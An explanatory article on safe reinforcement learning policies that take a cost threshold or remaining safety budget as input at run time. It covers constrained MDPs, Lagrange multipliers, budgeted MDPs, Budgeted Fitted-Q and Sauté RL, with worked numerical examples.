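# Safe reinforcement learning policies that take a cost threshold or safety budget at run time

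## What does it mean to give a policy its safety budget at run time?

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains a system to do a task well while keeping some measured harm under a limit. Usually an engineer fixes the limit before training, and changing it requires another training run. A smaller body of work makes the limit an input to the trained system. The operator enters a number, called the cost threshold or safety budget, and the system should keep the harm within that limit without further training.

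### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that makes a sequence of decisions as it interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and a reward function scores the result with a number r. For a self-driving car, the state might include its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, the actions would be steering and braking, and the reward could be the distance covered in that step. The agent chooses its actions using a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode.

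A single reward matters less than what the rewards add up to. The usual total is the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so the return differs from one episode to the next, and training aims at its average, the expected return R(π).

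The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can compare the available actions without trying each one.

### A second signal for cost

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs may not make a policy safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains that an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more than 100 in reward from elsewhere, or if the penalty has the wrong scale.

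The standard alternative records harm separately. Each step produces a reward and also a cost c, which is zero or positive. The car's cost might be one unit for every second it spends too close to another road user. Costs add up as rewards do, with their own value function and Q-function, and C(π) denotes the expected total cost under policy π. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem with both signals and a threshold ε on the second:

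maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε.

In one of Bista's exercises, one policy earns a return of 90 and incurs a cost of 12, while another earns 70 and incurs a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first because its return is higher. A CMDP with a cost limit of 8 allows only the second. If the limit rises to 12, the first is also allowed and becomes the better choice, even though the road and the car have not changed.

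Training commonly handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, which Bista calls a learned price. The agent maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − ε). After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above ε and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was below. In the exercise above, with the limit at 8, the first policy scores better when λ is zero, but its cost is 4 over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 20/7, about 2.9, the second policy scores better. Its cost is 3 under the limit, so λ starts to fall again. Bista warns of this kind of oscillation, and says that adjusting λ too slowly permits violations while adjusting it too strongly makes the policy too cautious.

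The price that comes out of this process belongs to the ε that went in, and so does the policy trained against it.

### One policy for every limit

In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) argue that the major limitation of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is that the budget has to be chosen before training and cannot change afterwards. They instead use budgeted Markov decision processes, Boutilier and Lu's extension of the CMDP in which the budget is adjustable. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) motivate the problem with a car that drives both on an empty highway and in a crowded urban area. A stricter limit generally means more cautious driving and less reward, so a car trained for only one of these settings would either drive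 too slowly on the highway or take too many risks around pedestrians.

So the policy gets one more input. In place of π(a|s) there is π(a|s, ε), the probability of action a in state s when the threshold is ε, and the problem becomes

for every ε in a chosen range, find the π(·|·, ε) that maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε.

A policy that takes its safety budget as an input at run time is a threshold-conditioned policy. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) developed a similar method for robotics in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They set a floor under the reward, such as a minimum walking speed, and minimise energy use. They feed the desired floor to the policy, the value functions and the Lagrange multiplier so that they don't have to solve a separate problem for each speed.

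Solutions to the CMDP, one for each threshold ε, together form a threshold-conditioned policy. Because ε can take infinitely many values and training can cover only a few, the hard part is zero-shot adaptation, which means keeping to a threshold that was absent from training without training further.

A simple alternative is to train a library of policies, one per threshold, and switch between them. Yao and colleagues reject this as sample-inefficient, because each policy needs its own training run and experience gathered under one limit is not reused for the next. Storage also grows with the number of limits, while a conditioned policy is a single network with one extra input. The library's builder must also guess which limits operators will want, whereas the builder of a conditioned policy needs to know only the range. If the library has policies for 5 and 10 and the operator asks for 7,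 the careful choice is the policy for 5, which gives up the reward that the unused allowance could have earned. One advantage of the library is that an engineer can test every policy at its own limit before anyone uses it, which is impossible for a policy that accepts a continuous range of limits.

How serious the data problem is depends on where the data come from. In online learning, the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. The trainer can therefore choose which thresholds to train on, and Yao and colleagues collect experience under a limited set of them. But the agent makes its mistakes in the real world, or in a simulator if a good one exists. A Lagrangian method does not prevent these mistakes, because the policy can exceed its limit while the multiplier λ is still adjusting.

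Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded transitions, without new interaction. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, illustrate it with ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes and anchorage zones where a ship can't be allowed to learn by trial and error. Ships broadcast their positions, speeds and headings through the automatic identification system, which leaves extensive records of how crews steered. But the trainer can't control what those records contain, and if no recorded voyage was especially cautious, they may offer little guidance for a very tight limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adjustable limits in the offline setting too, because requirements vary between deployments while most offline methods train for a single pre-specified threshold.

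### What the limit applies to

The condition C(π) ≤ ε limits the average total cost of an episode. A stricter condition requires an episode's total cost to stay at or below ε with probability one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the two as separate problems, the "expected cumulative" constraint and the "almost surely cumulative" one. Any policy that meets the second also meets the first, but a policy that meets the first can badly violate the second.

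Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show this with a very small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. At each step, the agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode. With a damage limit of five on every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so damage is always exactly five. If the limit of five applies only to average damage, that policy is still optimal, but so is one that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, which also has an expected reward of five. The second policy's damage varies randomly between episodes. One episode in six has no damage, about a third exceed five, and roughly one in six reaches ten or more.

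Carrara et al. and Yao et al. both state their limits as averages. An operator who enters 10 is therefore limiting the average cost over many trips, and the next trip may incur a cost of 20 without violating the constraint.

A related condition, covered in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires the agent to stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit on average cost can imply this if the cost is chosen suitably, but the two formulations are not equivalent. A limit can also apply to each step. Bohez and colleagues point out that a walking robot may satisfy a minimum speed on average even if its speed fluctuates wildly. Similarly, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated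 unsafe actions.

### The budget at the start and the budget now

The cost threshold is fixed for the whole episode, while the remaining budget falls as the policy incurs cost. If a car starts with a threshold of 10 and incurs 7 units of cost, its threshold is still 10 and its remaining budget is 3.

When the limit applies to every episode, the agent needs to know its remaining budget, which Castellano and colleagues define as the original limit minus the damage so far. In the left-or-right example, the agent has only one place to stand, so a policy that sees only the state treats its first visit and its sixth the same way. Castellano and colleagues observe that the only such policy to respect the limit goes right immediately and earns nothing. A policy that also receives the remaining budget can go left while the budget is positive and stop when it reaches zero. For a single fixed limit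 on the average, however, they cite a classical result that policies that see only the current state can do as well as policies with a full memory of the past.

When costs are discounted, the budget left after subtracting a step's cost is also divided by the discount factor γ. Brahmanage and Kumar give the exact update as (δ − c)/γ, where δ is the budget before the step and c is the cost just incurred. Future costs are discounted by one step less when measured from the new step, so the remaining budget has to be scaled up to match. For example, with γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes about 9.09 after a cost of 1.

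The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are budgets in the same units and either can be the policy's extra input. If a policy trained on original thresholds receives a 3 halfway through the journey, it will drive as if 3 were the budget for the whole journey.

### Why users should set a limit and not a weight

The operator could instead set λ, a fixed weight on cost in a score that combines reward and cost. Raising λ makes the policy more careful, as lowering the budget does, but it sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid a unit of cost without determining how much cost will result.

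*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for limits over penalty coefficients in deep learning generally. A coefficient "has no meaning on its own", because it only balances quantities that may have different units, and its effect is often nonlinear and seldom carries over from one task to another. A limit is in the units of the cost itself, so anyone can measure the result and check it. Relaxing a limit is also visible, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. In one example, a bisection search for the right coefficient needed seven complete training runs to make a neural network at least 50% sparse (at least half its parameters set to zero), while a method that works with the constraint directly could do it in one.

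Carrara and colleagues write that a car company using a weighted sum of speed and crashes cannot control where the best policy ends up between the two. Bohez and colleagues make the same observation about walking robots, where an engineer can easily specify a minimum speed or a maximum energy use, but not how much extra energy a given gain in speed is worth.

Sometimes the right weight does not exist. In the left-or-right example, a weight λ on damage makes each step to the left worth 1 − λ. The agent should go left for ever if the weight is below 1 and leave at once if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every choice ties. So no weight makes five steps to the left the single best choice, and limits of 5 and 50 correspond to the same weight. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for minimising cos x on the interval from 0 to π/2 while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. Every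 weight under 1 pushes x to π/2, which breaks the constraint. Every weight over 1 pushes x to 0, where the constraint holds with room to spare but the objective is at its worst.

They apply their argument only to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a weight may suit a preference better. An operator can also set a limit that no policy can meet, a problem that doesn't arise with weights. Some policy is best for any given weight, but in heavy enough traffic there may be no policy that holds the car's expected cost to zero.

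## How do the best policy and its reward change with the budget?

Each budget defines a separate CMDP, but these CMDPs differ only in the budget. If we write the CMDP as a linear program, we can see where the budget enters and find the shape of the curve relating it to the best achievable reward.

### The threshold in a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The CMDP doesn't have this form if the variables are the action probabilities π(a|s), because what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches the others. It does have this form if the variables are visit frequencies. Let ν(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the expected return. Cost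 works the same way, so the problem is:

maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ ε,

Σₐ ν(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s, a) P(s′|s, a) for every state s′,

and ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving there after taking action a in state s. The equation for s′ means that the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The threshold ε appears only on the right-hand side of the cost constraint, and the set of possible visit frequencies does not depend on it.

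The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains its main results for problems with finitely many states and actions, a shared discount factor and a fixed starting distribution. A solution gives the frequency ν(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and dividing it by the total frequency of state s gives the policy π(a|s). For any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, a policy built this way has the same visit frequencies, so memory brings no advantage under a single fixed limit on average cost.

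### The shape of the curve

Let R*(ε) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most ε. Every policy allowed under a lower budget is also allowed under a higher one, so R* never falls as ε rises.

R* is also concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the unit before it. We can show this by tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for two budgets. The expected cost and reward of this mixture are halfway between those of the two policies. The mixture therefore stays within the budget halfway between the two budgets, and the best policy for that budget must earn at least as much reward. The same argument with a biased coin covers every other budget in between.

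In finite problems, the curve consists of straight segments. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the achievable discounted returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape. Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, achieve the returns at its corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the equivalent result for long-run averages. With one reward and one cost, the shape is a polygon, and R* follows its upper boundary from the lowest cost to the highest reward.

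Suppose this edge has three corners, which belong to the following deterministic policies:

- A costs 2 and earns 10.
- B costs 10 and earns 30.
- C costs 30 and earns 40.

For simplicity, each policy's cost and reward are the same in every episode. B and C each exceed a budget of 6, and A leaves 4 units of it unused. Choosing A or B with equal chance at the start of each episode gives an expected cost of 6 and an expected reward of 20. For any budget ε between 2 and 10, the probability of choosing B should be (ε − 2)/(10 − 2). Carrara and colleagues use the same formula to mix two actions in what they call a convex-hull policy.

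| Budget | Best choice | Expected reward | Optimal multiplier λ | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None exists | – | – | – |
| 2 | A | 10 | 2.5 or more | None |
| 6 | A or B, equal chance | 20 | 2.5 | Half |
| 10 | B | 30 | 0.5 to 2.5 | None |
| 20 | B or C, equal chance | 35 | 0.5 | Half |
| 30 | C | 40 | 0 to 0.5 | None |
| Above 30 | C | 40 | 0 | None |

The minimum achievable cost (the lowest expected cost of any policy) is 2 here, so no policy can meet a budget below 2. Raising the budget above 30 doesn't increase the reward, because C already has the highest reward of any policy.

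The curve of best reward against budget depends on where episodes start. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how the best reward changes with the starting distribution μ, which, like the budget, appears on the right-hand side of the linear program. The best policy can change too. In a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent that starts in the left-hand state in 60% of episodes should stay there with probability 1/3. If it starts there in 80% of episodes, the probability rises to 3/4 under the same limit.

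### The slope is the Lagrange multiplier

Between A and B, 8 extra units of budget add 20 to the reward, a slope of 2.5. Between B and C, 20 extra units add 10, a slope of 0.5. These slopes are the optimal Lagrange multipliers. If we subtract λ from the reward for each unit of cost, A, B and C score 10 − 2λ, 30 − 10λ and 40 − 30λ. A scores highest when λ is above 2.5, C when it is below 0.5, and B in between. At 2.5, A and B tie, so both can appear in the best mixture for a budget of 6.

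An operator can therefore use the multiplier to work out how much reward a slightly looser limit would add. For larger changes, the multiplier gives only an upper bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that the added reward is at most the change in the limit times the multiplier at the stricter limit. Loosening the limit from 6 to 8 adds 5 to the reward, which equals the bound. Loosening it from 6 to 20 adds 15, compared with a bound of 35, because the curve flattens at B.

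The slope can be very steep when the limit is close to the minimum achievable cost. The gap between the two is called the slack, and Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, bound the multiplier by a quantity that grows as the slack shrinks. With little slack, a small error in estimating cost can wrongly rule out the best policy and lose a lot of reward. If the learned policy must not exceed the limit at all, halving the slack quadruples the number of samples needed for training in the worst case. If small violations are acceptable, the number of samples doesn't depend on the slack and is roughly the same as with no constraint.

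### When the multiplier gives the right answer

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of R(π) − λ(C(π) − ε) over all policies is at least R*(ε). With a budget of ε = 6, this maximum is 26 at λ = 1, 22 at λ = 3, and 20 at λ = 2.5. The true optimum, R*(6), is also 20. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such maximum over all λ ≥ 0 and R*(ε), so it is zero here.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds generally, including for continuous states and actions, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy's cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the concavity of R*, so it works even though the problem is not convex in the policy. In the example, a budget of exactly 2 fails Slater's condition. A multiplier still exists because the problem is finite, but with infinitely many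 actions there may be no finite multiplier at such a limit (Beutler and Ross, 1985, *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*).

The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose any policy. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a term proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy, divided by 1 − γ. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often can't approximate every policy well, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that swerves left half the time and right half the time. In their gridworld test, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge, coarser policies had larger gaps, and the coarsest failed to learn the task.

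Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. In an example from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), the policy must meet its limit for every transition probability in a range, and the gap is positive unless the range is a single value.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without randomisation, an agent choosing among A, B and C would earn a reward of 10 at every budget from 2 up to just under 10. At a budget of 9.9, a mixture earns 29.75.

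The best policy needs little randomness. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, show that a problem with J limits needs a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies, so one cost limit needs at most two. A single policy that randomizes its actions can also be optimal. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with J limits, some optimal policy uses at most J more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, this policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

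Even this much randomness may be hard to accept. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions autonomous driving as a case where random choices raise problems of accountability and explanation. But requiring a deterministic policy gives up reward, and even checking whether one exists that meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

A mixture is hard to find with Lagrangian training. With a budget of 6, λ oscillates around 2.5 and the agent switches between A, which is 4 under budget, and B, which is 4 over. The average over many rounds is correct, but a trainer who keeps only the latest policy gets either A or B.

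*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at every step solves the problem. But every policy gets the same score at the optimal multipliers, as in the left-or-right example. In the experiment, the learned policy switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and met the requirement only on average over time.

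One remedy is to keep the policies from all the training rounds and draw one at random, as Vaswani and colleagues do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that this requires averaging the policies rather than the network parameters, so every network may have to be stored. Their method instead keeps adjusting the multiplier while the agent runs.

### Behaviour around a kink

At a budget of 9, the best mixture uses A in one episode out of eight and B in the rest. At 11, it no longer uses A and uses C in one episode out of twenty. The average cost changes smoothly, but C's behaviour is new, and another unit of budget now adds 0.5 to the average reward instead of 2.5. Luo and Pappas show that neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, so the state in which the agent randomises may also change at the kink.

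A network that cannot randomise has to switch from policy A to B at a budget of 10 and from B to C at 30. A network whose output varies smoothly with the budget will change gradually between the policies instead, with no guarantee that the behaviour in between is good. Mixing whole policies is safer but can lose reward if the trained budgets are far apart. For example, a mixture of A and C for a budget of 10 keeps to the limit on average but earns only about 18.6, compared with 30 for B.

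### Mixing policies and mixing actions

Choosing randomly between two policies once per episode is different from choosing at every step. Beutler and Ross call it "tempting-but erroneous" to assume that averaging two policies' action probabilities also averages their long-run visit frequencies.

Suppose the agent runs without a break, the figures for A and B are long-run averages, and the two policies differ only at one junction. The agent is at the junction in 10% of steps under A and 30% under B. If it tosses a fair coin at each visit to choose between the two policies' actions, it takes three times as long to return after A's action as after B's. It therefore spends three-quarters of its time behaving like A, which gives a cost of 4 and a reward of 15. Luo and Pappas give a formula for the correct probability of choosing A's action. Here it is 1/4, which brings the cost back to 6 and the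 reward to 20.

A coin with the wrong probability can be corrected, but mixing actions can also produce behaviour worse than either policy. Suppose A takes one road and B another, and each road has a second decision that only the policy trained on it makes well. If a fair coin picks the policy at each decision, the agent follows A throughout in a quarter of episodes and B throughout in another quarter. In the other half, it takes one policy's road and then the other policy's action. If such an episode costs 20 and earns nothing, the average cost is 13 and the average reward 10, which is more than twice the budget for no more reward than A alone. This cannot happen if both policies choose optimally under the shared penalty on cost in every state, including states they never normally visit, but training gives little assurance of that. Averaging numerical actions is even riskier. If one policy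 steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average may steer straight into it.

### An average that many episodes exceed

Even a correct mixture of whole policies keeps to its budget only on average. If one policy costs 2 per episode and the other costs 10, a mixture with a budget of 6 uses each for half the episodes. With a budget of 9.9, almost 99% of episodes exceed the budget, each by 0.1. With a budget of 2.1, only one episode in eighty exceeds it, but by 7.9. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same objection to budgeted methods that limit expected cost.

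If every episode had to cost no more than 6, only A of the three policies would be allowed, and the reward would fall from 20 to 10. An agent might recover some of that loss by acting like B at first and becoming more cautious as its remaining budget shrank.

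## Should the policy see the original limit or what is left of it?

A policy of the form π(a|s, ε) receives the same threshold ε at every step. If two episodes reach the same state, one with almost no accumulated cost and the other with its limit nearly used up, the policy gets identical inputs and can't treat them differently. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that must cross a hazardous area to reach its goal. Two routes that each stay within the limit meet in the middle, but switching from one to the other there can exceed it.

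Suppose the cost limit is 10 and two routes meet at a crossing. The northern route costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, and the southern route costs 2 before and 8 after. A robot that starts on the northern route and finishes on the southern one incurs a cost of 16. A policy that sees only the robot's position and the limit can avoid this by always finishing on the northern route, but a robot that came from the south then incurs only 4 and gives up any reward it could have gained by using the other 6. If the policy sees the remaining budget instead of the limit, it sees 2 at the crossing after a northern start and 8 after a southern start, so it can choose the right ending for each. The remaining budget equals the limit at the start of the episode, so the policy still needs only one extra input.

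A policy needs to see the remaining budget when the limit applies to every episode, but generally not when there is a single limit on the average. At the crossing, a policy with a limit on the average can randomise between the two endings so that its average cost meets the limit. Seeing the remaining budget may still make a good policy easier to learn.

### Splitting a budget between possible futures

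Planning with a remaining resource is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) planned for thousands of tasks that shared resources, and gave each task a value function that depended on the resources available to it. In control theory, Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005) limited total control effort by adding the remaining effort to the state and requiring it to be non-negative at the end.

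In 2016, Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the budgeted Markov decision process. Their problem was online advertising, where an advertiser has one pot of money for many users and wants to know how much each user is worth spending on. A CMDP with a fixed limit per user can't answer that. They therefore computed the best value V(s, b) for every state s and every budget b. With t steps to go, it satisfies

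Vₜ(s, b) = max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′, b(s′)) ]

subject to c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) b(s′) ≤ b,

where the maximum is over the action a and over a separate budget b(s′) for each possible next state. The action's own cost comes out of b, and the planner divides the rest between the possible futures, weighting each by its probability.

For example, a planner has a budget of 6 and spends 1 on a first advertisement. The user then turns out to be either keen or lukewarm, with equal probability. Each further unit of spending, up to 10, brings in 3 from a keen user and 1 from a lukewarm one. Ignoring discounting, the remaining 5 units limit only the average spending across the two outcomes, so the planner can spend 10 on a keen user and nothing on a lukewarm one. This earns 15 on average, compared with 10 if each gets 5. But total spending is then 11 on half of the users, almost twice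 the budget. Boutilier and Lu consider a limit in expectation suitable when a policy runs many times and money can move between runs, as it can in advertising.

They prove that V(s, b) never falls as b rises and is concave in b. With randomised policies and a finite number of steps, its graph against b consists of straight segments, like the curve R* in the previous section. A greedy procedure finds the best split by giving each unit of budget to the next state where it adds the most value. However, the method needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, and the number of budget levels it must track can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

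### A policy that sets its own next budget

Carrara and colleagues extended budgeted decision processes to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their policy receives a state s and a budget β, and outputs an action a and a budget βₐ for the next step. The budget is therefore part of both the state and the action, and the policy itself decides how the budget changes.

The problem only makes sense for budgets that some policy can meet. The paper defines a budget β as feasible if some policy has an expected cost of at least β, which appears to be a misprint, since the cost must be at most β. The inequality is correct in its definition of an admissible policy. The best policy is the admissible one with the most reward or, if several tie, the one among them with the lowest cost.

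The method keeps two Q-functions, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate for an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. With a budget, the next action with the highest Q_r may exceed the budget. At each next state, the budgeted Bellman operator therefore finds the probability distribution over pairs (a, βₐ) that has the highest average Q_r while keeping the average Q_c at or below β. It then adds the immediate reward to the discounted average Q_r of that distribution, and the immediate cost to its discounted average Q_c.

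The convex-hull policy solves this small problem geometrically. Each pair (a, βₐ) is a point with Q_c on the horizontal axis and Q_r on the vertical axis. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost point with the highest reward, discards every point that costs more, and draws the upper edge of the convex hull around the rest. It then mixes the neighbouring corners on either side of β so that the average cost is exactly β, as with policies A and B earlier. If β is larger than the cost of every corner, the algorithm takes the corner with the highest reward. As printed, it does the same when β is smaller than the cost of every corner, where the highest-reward action is the worst choice. Carrara and colleagues exclude that case by assuming feasible budgets, but an error in estimating Q_c could cause it.

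Their policy also has less freedom than Boutilier and Lu's, because it sets βₐ before it knows the next state and so gives every possible next state the same budget. In the advertising example, the greedy rule with a next budget of 5 spends 5 on both keen and lukewarm users and earns 10 instead of 15. Carrara and colleagues present a proof that the greedy policy is optimal for every state and budget, but the proof does not seem to account for trading budget between next states.

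### Why the updates may not converge

The ordinary Bellman update is a contraction, meaning each application shrinks the distance between any two estimates by a factor of γ, so repeating it always leads to the same answer. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted operator is not a contraction when there are at least two actions.

Their counterexample uses two estimates that differ by a tiny amount h. In the first, a cautious action has zero cost and zero reward, while a bold action has cost h and reward 1/γ. The second adds h to both costs. If the budget is h, the bold action is within budget under the first estimate, but only the cautious action is under the second. After one update, the two reward estimates differ by γ × 1/γ = 1, however small h was. With h = 0.001, the gap has grown a thousandfold. Repeated updates are therefore not guaranteed to converge, or to have only one possible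 end point.

Training did converge in the experiments, and Carrara and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain why. The counterexample depends on a tiny increase in cost bringing a large increase in reward. They conjecture that if one more unit of Q_c never adds more than L to Q_r, and L is less than 1/γ − 1, then each update shrinks distances by a factor of γ(L + 1), which is below 1. This condition is strict, since L must be below about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and below about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Measuring cost in smaller units lowers L, but at γ = 1 the condition requires a negative L, which is impossible in any units. The dialogue experiment described below used γ = 1, so the conjecture can't explain why training converged there. The sketched proof also doesn't show that L stays within its bound after an update, as repeated updates would require.

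### Budgeted Fitted-Q in dialogue and driving

The resulting training algorithm, Budgeted Fitted-Q, repeatedly collects a batch of transitions, computes targets with the budgeted operator and fits a neural network to them. The network has a separate encoder for the budget because the budget is a single number, while there may be many state variables. Computing the targets is slow because each recorded transition needs its own convex hull, computed over all actions and a grid of 101 budgets from 0 to 1.

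The batch also needs useful experience for every budget, and an agent that explores by seeking reward learns little about cautious behaviour. Carrara and colleagues therefore draw each episode's starting budget uniformly from the whole range, and restrict random exploration to next budgets that average at most β. They tested this in a maze with a risky corridor that had high reward and high cost, and a safe corridor that had low reward and no cost. A reward-seeking explorer gathered its data almost entirely in the risky corridor, and the policy trained on that data did badly at low budgets. With uniformly drawn budgets, the data covered both corridors and the policy did well across the range.

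In the dialogue task, a system has ten turns to obtain three pieces of information from a simulated caller, such as the area, price range and cuisine for a restaurant booking. It can ask for a spoken answer, which it misunderstands 60% of the time, or ask the caller to use a numeric keypad, which prevents errors but may make the caller hang up, and hanging up is the cost. In a sample dialogue with a budget of 0, the system never asked for keypad input and ran out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, it asked for keypad input when it had low confidence in the spoken answers, and the caller eventually hung up.

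In the driving task, a car earns reward for speed on a two-lane road, with slow traffic ahead and oncoming traffic in the other lane. Each step in the oncoming lane adds 1/H to the cost, where H is the length of the episode, so a budget of 0.2 is meant to let the car spend a fifth of the episode there. With a budget of 1, the car pulled out at once and drove as fast as it could. With 0.2, it sometimes overtook and then returned to its lane.

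The policy kept to every budget in the dialogue task. In the driving task, a budget of 0 should have kept the car out of the oncoming lane, but the average cost was about 0.1, meaning the car spent roughly a tenth of the drive there. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimates of Q_c, caused by sampled transitions and neural network errors. An underestimate of cost makes a risky action appear to fit the budget, and nothing later in the episode corrects it, because the next budget comes from the policy's output, not from the cost the car has incurred.

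### Sauté RL and the exact update

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, keep that record. The name is short for "safety augmented". Their policy has no say in the budget. The remaining budget z starts at the threshold d and follows the same update as in Brahmanage and Kumar's work, where c is the actual cost of the step:

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

The update has the same form at every step, so the policy doesn't need the time step as an input. Costs are never negative, so a total that has passed d can't fall back below it. Keeping z at or above zero at every step is therefore the same as keeping the episode's total cost within d.

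The method also changes the reward. The agent earns its normal reward while z is at least zero, but once z is negative, it receives a penalty of n at every step instead. No separate constraint remains, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues implemented the method as a wrapper around the simulator and tried it with five algorithms. In a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the three that learn without a model of the environment all produced policies that kept every test episode within the budget.

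Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under an infinite penalty has a finite expected loss, it stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. They also prove that, under mild conditions such as bounded rewards, for any finite n some optimal policy depends only on s and z, so a policy that sees what is left of the budget does not also need the original limit to act optimally. As n grows, the optimal values for finite n provably approach those for the infinite penalty.

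Sootla and colleagues do not prove that any particular finite penalty n keeps the agent within its budget, and they acknowledge that a large n may approximate the infinite penalty poorly in some settings. Suppose breaking the limit brings a total penalty of 100, and a shortcut earns 5 extra with a 1% chance of breaking it. The expected penalty is only 1, so the best policy takes the shortcut. Raising the total penalty to 600 rules out this shortcut but still permits one with the same gain and a 0.1% risk. A violation near the end of an episode also incurs a smaller total penalty than an early one, because fewer steps remain to penalise.

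On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step lies between 0 and 1. Still, 95% of episodes cost less than 40 at every value of n tested. Even n = 0 discourages violations, because an agent that exceeds the budget earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

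They also removed z from the policy's inputs and kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy became much too cautious, left part of its budget unused and performed far worse. On the single pendulum, removing z made little difference. Episodes there all started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given time was similar in all of them, and including it as an input added little information.

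### Budgets that were not used in training

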